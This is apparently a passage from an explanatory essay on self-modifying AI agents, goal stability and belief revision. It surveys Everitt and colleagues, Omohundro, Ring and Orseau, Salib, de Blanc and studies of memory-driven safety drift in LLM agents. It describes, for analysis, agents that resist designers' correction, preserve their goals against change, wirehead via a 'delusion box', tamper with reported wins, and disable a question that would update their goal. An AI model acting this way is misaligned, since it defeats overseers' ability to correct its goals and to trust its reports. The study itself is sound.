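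They propose two gates for accepting a rewrite. One requires the new version to stay within a fixed set of hypotheses G, whose VC dimension is at most K. The other requires it to make clearly fewer errors on separate validation data:

measured error (new) ≤ measured error (old) − (2ε + τ).

Here ε is a bound on how far the measured error of any hypothesis in G is likely to be from its true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The margin includes ε twice because the measured errors of both versions may be off. In the worst case, the new version's true error is ε higher than measured and the old version's is ε lower, but the new version is still better by τ.

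Suppose the old version makes errors on 20% of the validation examples, ε is 3 points and τ is 1 point. The new version passes only if its measured error is 13% or less. By contrast, the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator when another has a higher estimated score. If each estimate may be off by 3 points, an evaluator with 65% accuracy could score 68% and replace one with 70% accuracy that scored 67%. Iacob and colleagues prove that a replacement can be worse by at most twice the error in the estimates. The two gates rule out such losses with high probability, but they also reject many real improvements, and would usually reject a rewrite that cut errors from 20% to 16%.

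The gates work together, because ε grows with flexibility. It is proportional to

√((K + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, ε is about 3.6 points for K = 10 and about 32 points for K = 1,000. In the second case, no version could pass unless it cut the error by more than 60 points. An agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of rewrites, as long as nobody used those data to choose G or the thresholds.

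In a simulated test, an agent with the two gates accepted a few early changes and then stopped. Agents without the gates kept changing, and their errors on new data increased. The result fits the theory, but the theory is hard to apply to large models. One bound on the VC dimension of a neural network grows with W log W, where W is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, ignoring constants, an ε of 3 points would require more than 100 trillion validation examples. Large networks often learn well without such a guarantee, because the guarantee has to cover every possible source of data, including sources far less orderly than the real world.

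The validation gate could also test whether a rewrite improves the agent's beliefs. Wang and colleagues mostly count errors, but their general results, with a suitable measure of flexibility, allow any loss between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score for yes-or-no claims. An agent that used the Brier score would reject the rewrite that made the history program faster but overconfident, unless a large enough gain elsewhere made up for it.

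### Changing code or changing habits

An agent that rewrites its own code can change more of how it forms beliefs than one that only revises its lessons. ForecastCompass can revise its lessons about evidence, but it can't switch from weekly to daily reviews of them or replace the software that compares its two attempts. An agent that edits its code could do both. In practice, the difference is smaller, because the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the weights of its language model. If the model is overconfident about dates, the agent can only work around the fault. RLCR does change the weights, which are part of the belief-forming procedure.

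A system with only reflective capacity can recover more easily from a bad change. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagined an AI with fixed algorithms for thinking and deciding and a store of beliefs that it could update. Even if it concluded that it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of π, it couldn't. The commenter admitted that the same restriction might keep it from becoming very intelligent. A logical inductor that set every price to zero one day would recover, because the algorithm that corrects its prices would still be running. A Gödel machine that deleted its proof searcher because of a false axiom might have no way to discover the mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine is safer in this respect because its archive keeps earlier versions, though restoring one can't undo what a bad version has already done in the world.

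People can also check some changes more easily than others. Anyone can read a lesson such as "do not count correlated signals twice", although CogRSI's rules show that a readable lesson may not describe what the model does. An edit to a program is harder to read, but it determines what the program does, and a reviewer can run the old and new versions on the same cases. A formal proof is the easiest to check, because a small, fixed program can verify each step without analyzing the rewrite itself. All of these checks work only if the agent cannot edit the checker, the test cases or the record of what it changed.

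## Agents that can change their own goals

An agent that can rewrite its own code may also be able to rewrite the part that defines its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when it would have a reason to do so. In the paper's model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens by typing a command. After that it has no reason to play well, and its only remaining concern is that nobody changes the setting back.

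### Three ways to value the future

Whether an agent would type that command depends on how it estimates the value of its future. Suppose an agent will play one game a day for ten days. Its goal is to win at chess, and it expects to win six games. If it changed its goal to winning at checkers, it would play only checkers and win nine.

| Agent | How it scores its future | Keep chess | Switch to checkers |
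|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whichever goal it will have at the time | 6 | 9 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how its changed self will act | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent switches goals. It would gain even more from a goal that gives every outcome the maximum score, and Everitt and colleagues prove that adopting such a goal is always optimal for this kind of agent. The ignorant agent is indifferent between switching and keeping its goal, because it assumes that it will keep playing chess even after it stops caring about chess. It could therefore change its goal by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its current goal.

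The realistic agent gives an action a the value

Q_t(a) = E[u_t + γV_t(π_{t+1})].

Here u_t is the next step's score under the present goal, and γ is a discount factor below 1 for later steps. The policy π_{t+1} is how the agent will choose actions after taking action a, and V_t is the value of following that policy, judged by the present goal. An agent makes the hedonistic mistake if it uses u_{t+1} instead of u_t, and the ignorant mistake if it uses its present policy instead of π_{t+1}.

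Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will keep acting optimally by its original goal, however often it modifies itself. It may still adopt faster code, as a Gödel machine might. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also does not rule out another kind of cheating, in which the agent keeps its goal of earning reward but tampers with the chess program to make it report wins.

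### Why an agent would protect its goal

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless something counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) includes protecting the utility function among them. If someone changed a book-loving agent's goal to burning books, the agent would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now wants. It should therefore guard its goal carefully, especially when it edits itself.

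He allows for a few exceptions. An agent might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage if it never expects to use that part. It might also add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals so they believe it would retaliate even if that left it worse off. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds the case of a defeated military system that accepts a change of goals to avoid destruction. Suppose a chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games if left alone, none if its captors scrap it, and 500 if it agrees to spend half its time on their work. Once captured, it should agree, because 500 chess wins are better than none.

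Everitt and colleagues' results narrow Omohundro's claim to agents that can foresee the effects of changing their goals and that judge those effects by their present goals. An advanced system could lack either feature. Everitt and colleagues also point out that the realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it if they specified the wrong goal.

A realistic agent may also damage its own beliefs. Designers often make an agent try actions that look inferior, because otherwise it may never discover that its model of the world is wrong. The agent usually expects these experiments to lower its utility, so a realistic agent may remove them from its code and keep its false model along with its goal.

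### An agent that controls its own observations

The goal an agent protects may also give it a reason to avoid the truth. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers four ideal agents with access to a "delusion box", which lets them rewrite their observations before receiving them. One agent seeks reward and uses the box to set its reward to the maximum. Another, whose goal is to observe a certain result, fakes the observations. A third seeks correct predictions and feeds itself an easily predicted sequence, because real observations might surprise it.

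The fourth agent seeks knowledge by looking for observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the world beyond the box from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the best agent of this kind won't use the box consistently.

The difference between the last two agents matters for any system that revises its beliefs to improve a score. The prediction-seeker would make accurate, well-calibrated predictions but know almost nothing about its surroundings. A developer who rewards accuracy therefore also has to control which questions the system answers. The result concerns ideal agents that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau support most of it with informal arguments instead of proofs.

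The reward-seeker doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be its credence that the box exists, and r its expected reward, between 0 and 1, if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if everything goes perfectly in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the agent needs a credence of about 67%.

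Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a delusion box has nothing more to gain from the outside world, but it can lose its code and with it the reward. In the simplified case they analyse, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

An agent may willingly give up its code. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent can get an extremely high reward by making itself unable to act again, apart from some default action. Suppose the offer is worth 100 points if genuine and nothing if false, and the agent would otherwise earn 60. It should accept only if its credence in the offer is above 60%. Good calibration protects the agent's goal here, because an agent that is 90% confident when only half of such offers are genuine would give up 60 points for an expected 50,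 and couldn't correct the mistake afterwards.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

A realistic agent has to know what its changed self would want. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI will often be unable to find this out, and may refuse to improve itself for the same reason people worry about creating AI more capable than they are.

In his example, an AI is rewarded in training for making paper clips but learns to value bending metal, because bending metal earned the reward. It could train a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would be an improvement by the standard of the training reward, but to the first AI it would be a rival that wastes metal. The first AI can't copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal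 is spread across billions of weights that it doesn't know how to interpret. It could avoid this problem by making an exact copy of itself, but if it values the metal that it bends itself, its copy will value the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete.

Salib considers the order in which an AI might acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and giving a successor the goals it intends. The AI pauses at some point in three of the six possible orders, those where it recognises the risk before it can control its successor's goals. In the other three, it improves itself as far as it can without stopping. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest ability and controlling the successor's goals the hardest, so he expects a pause, possibly a long one.

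The argument gives an AI a reason to refuse, but a refusal might not matter if developers make the decision, since they can train a more capable successor whatever the present model prefers. The argument also requires an AI with lasting goals beyond its current task, because a system without them would have nothing to protect. To an AI with such goals, changing only how it forms beliefs might look like a safe way to improve.

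### Faults that survive reflection

A reasoner that wants accurate beliefs can use that standard to recognise some of its own faults, such as overconfidence that shows up in its track record. An agent with a bad goal has no comparable reason to change, because it judges the goal by that same goal. For example, an agent that wants only paper clips will conclude, after careful thought, that keeping this goal leads to the most paper clips.

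Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term for a property of an agent that could take several values, where an agent with any one of them would choose to keep it. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and doesn't want them, and a paper clip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it like Gandhi. Difficulty with general relativity doesn't meet this definition, because a self-improving AI should overcome it as it learns about the world.

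Bad beliefs can also survive reflection if they come from a bad prior, which is the set of credences a reasoner has before it sees the evidence. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim 1%, and the evidence available to people supports 30%. Calculating with its own 1% credence, the reasoner expects a Brier penalty of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 if it keeps that credence, and 0.0099 + 0.29² = 0.094 if it moves to 30%. The Brier score rewards honesty because every reasoner expects the lowest penalty from its present credences, and this holds even when those credences are bad.

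New evidence usually solves the problem. Suppose a reasoner gives 1% credence to the claim that a reference book gets 30% of its dates wrong, and 99% to the alternative that it gets 2% wrong. Each error it finds multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by 0.30/0.02 = 15. If the first two dates it checks are both wrong, the odds rise from 1:99 to 225:99, and its credence in the claim rises to about 69%. If its credence had started at exactly zero, it would have stayed there no matter how many errors the reasoner found.

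An agent can also have a bad prior about questions that no track record will settle. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless the agent hands over some money. If the agent's credence in such threats falls more slowly than the number of people threatened grows, it will always pay if the threat is large enough. Years of accurate forecasts about elections and fuel prices would not correct this prior.

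One commenter on the Arbital page suggests building a system that treats its current prior as provisional and defers to people by adopting whatever prior they would endorse after reflection. Another replies that the system still has to predict what people would endorse. If its designer had never heard of Pascal's mugging, the system might behave sensibly in training and fail later, when it became powerful enough for unusual cases to matter. The first commenter doubts that such cases come up for the kind of system he has in mind. Deference would at least let people correct a prior that the system could not recognise as bad, if they noticed the problem in time.

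### When a better model removes the terms of the goal

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how revising beliefs might disrupt an agent's goal, which the revisions discussed so far have left intact. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its beliefs improve but its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, after the agent's ontology, the set of things and states that its model of the world contains.

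He proposes to translate the goal through a mapping φ, which gives, for each state in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The utility of a new state s′ is then

U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) U_old(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s.

To find φ, a program looks for a pair of translations, from new to old and back, that let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The observations the two models predict should match as well. The search doesn't use the names of the states.

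In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs gave the correspondences in the second column. The last column applies them to a different goal, standing second from the left.

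| New position | Corresponding old position | Utility, goal: right end | Utility, goal: second from left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent still goes to the right end. The other goal changes slightly. The agent now gets about half the full score for standing in the middle, so it would go there if something blocked position 2. Nobody chose this preference. It results from translating the goal in a way that preserves the structure of the model, without using any information about why anyone wanted the agent to stand at position 2.

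De Blanc considers the method a first attempt. It works only for models with a limited number of states and needs too much computation for large ones. The search also found several solutions, and in a more complicated case these might give the agent different goals.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, because the observations stay the same when the model changes. But then the agent could satisfy the goal with a delusion box.

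### Memory that changes conduct

Language models don't have a separate utility function that anyone could inspect or translate, so researchers look for changes in what the models say and do.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's answers and choice of tools before and after it takes in more text. In some tests another agent tries to persuade the model, and in others the model just reads or does research.

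*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) provides more direct evidence about safety. It reports that several language models never acted unsafely when tested without memory, but did once they had a memory of past successes and failures. Researchers wrote some of these memories by hand, so the test shows that memory can change conduct, but not how often it would in ordinary use. In another experiment, an agent's safety held steady as it gained experience, then collapsed at round 60.

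*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tests how ordinary experience affects an agent while the model's weights stay fixed. In one setting, the agent builds up a memory from harmless household tasks. The researchers then give it harmful household instructions and compare its responses with those it gave before it had the memory. Any consistent difference must come from the memory.

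An agent can also distort a goal when it summarises its memory. A note that reads "prefers a window seat on long flights" might become "prefers window seats" after one summary and "always book window seats" after another. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls such changes semantic drift, and uses "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases built up in memory.

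A developer who compares each version of an agent only with the previous one can easily miss small changes that add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each generation. After 50 generations it keeps 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of the original level. Comparing each version with the first as well would reveal this decline much sooner. In real systems the changes may be uneven, and some may be improvements.

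A change in conduct doesn't prove that a goal has changed. Suppose a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds earn high ratings, and begins to offer refunds to people who only had a question. Perhaps it aimed at high ratings all along and has now learned how to get them, or perhaps it acquired a new aim from the records. Either way, learning something true and well supported has made its conduct worse. A developer could tell the agent that nobody will rate the next conversations. If the unnecessary refunds stop, it was probably pursuing ratings.

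### Whether better beliefs make an agent safer

Accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, including harmful ones. Salib states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any set of goals is compatible with any level of capability. Suppose an agent sells worthless insurance by telephone and can call 100 people out of 1,000. If one person in ten would buy, the agent sells about 10 policies by calling at random. If it learns to predict who will buy, and 60% of the people it selects do so, it sells 60 policies and cheats about six times as many people.

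There are also good reasons to think that better beliefs make agents safer. Many harmful acts result from misunderstanding, as when a cleaning robot mistakes a letter for rubbish and throws it away. An agent that understands people better will make fewer such mistakes, and one that knows how uncertain it is can ask before it acts. The proposal to build systems that defer to human judgment also depends on accurate beliefs, because a system can't follow people's considered wishes if it is wrong about what they are.

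How much this helps depends on what the agent's goal refers to. Suppose a kitchen robot is 70% confident that its owner wants tea and 30% confident that she wants coffee. If its goal is to make whatever she wants, it expects to succeed 70% of the time if it makes tea without asking and 100% of the time if it asks first. Asking therefore raises its expected success rate by 30 percentage points, and the answer changes its beliefs but not its goal.

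Now suppose that the robot's goal is to make tea, and its designers have set it up so that her answer changes the goal to making coffee if she wants coffee. Judged by the present goal, asking leads to tea only 70% of the time, while disabling the question leads to tea every time, so asking now leaves the robot 30 points worse off. Everitt and colleagues warn of this problem in systems that learn their goals, because a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop learning if learning changes its utility function.

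The second robot could understand that its owner wants coffee. Salib points out that people are in a similar position. They have known since Darwin that natural selection favoured traits that help them leave descendants, but they still care more about food and pleasure than about genetic fitness. Designers therefore have to make an agent that can work out what people want and also cares about it. Better beliefs make an agent safer if it does care, but they would only make it easier for the tea-making robot to find the code containing the question.
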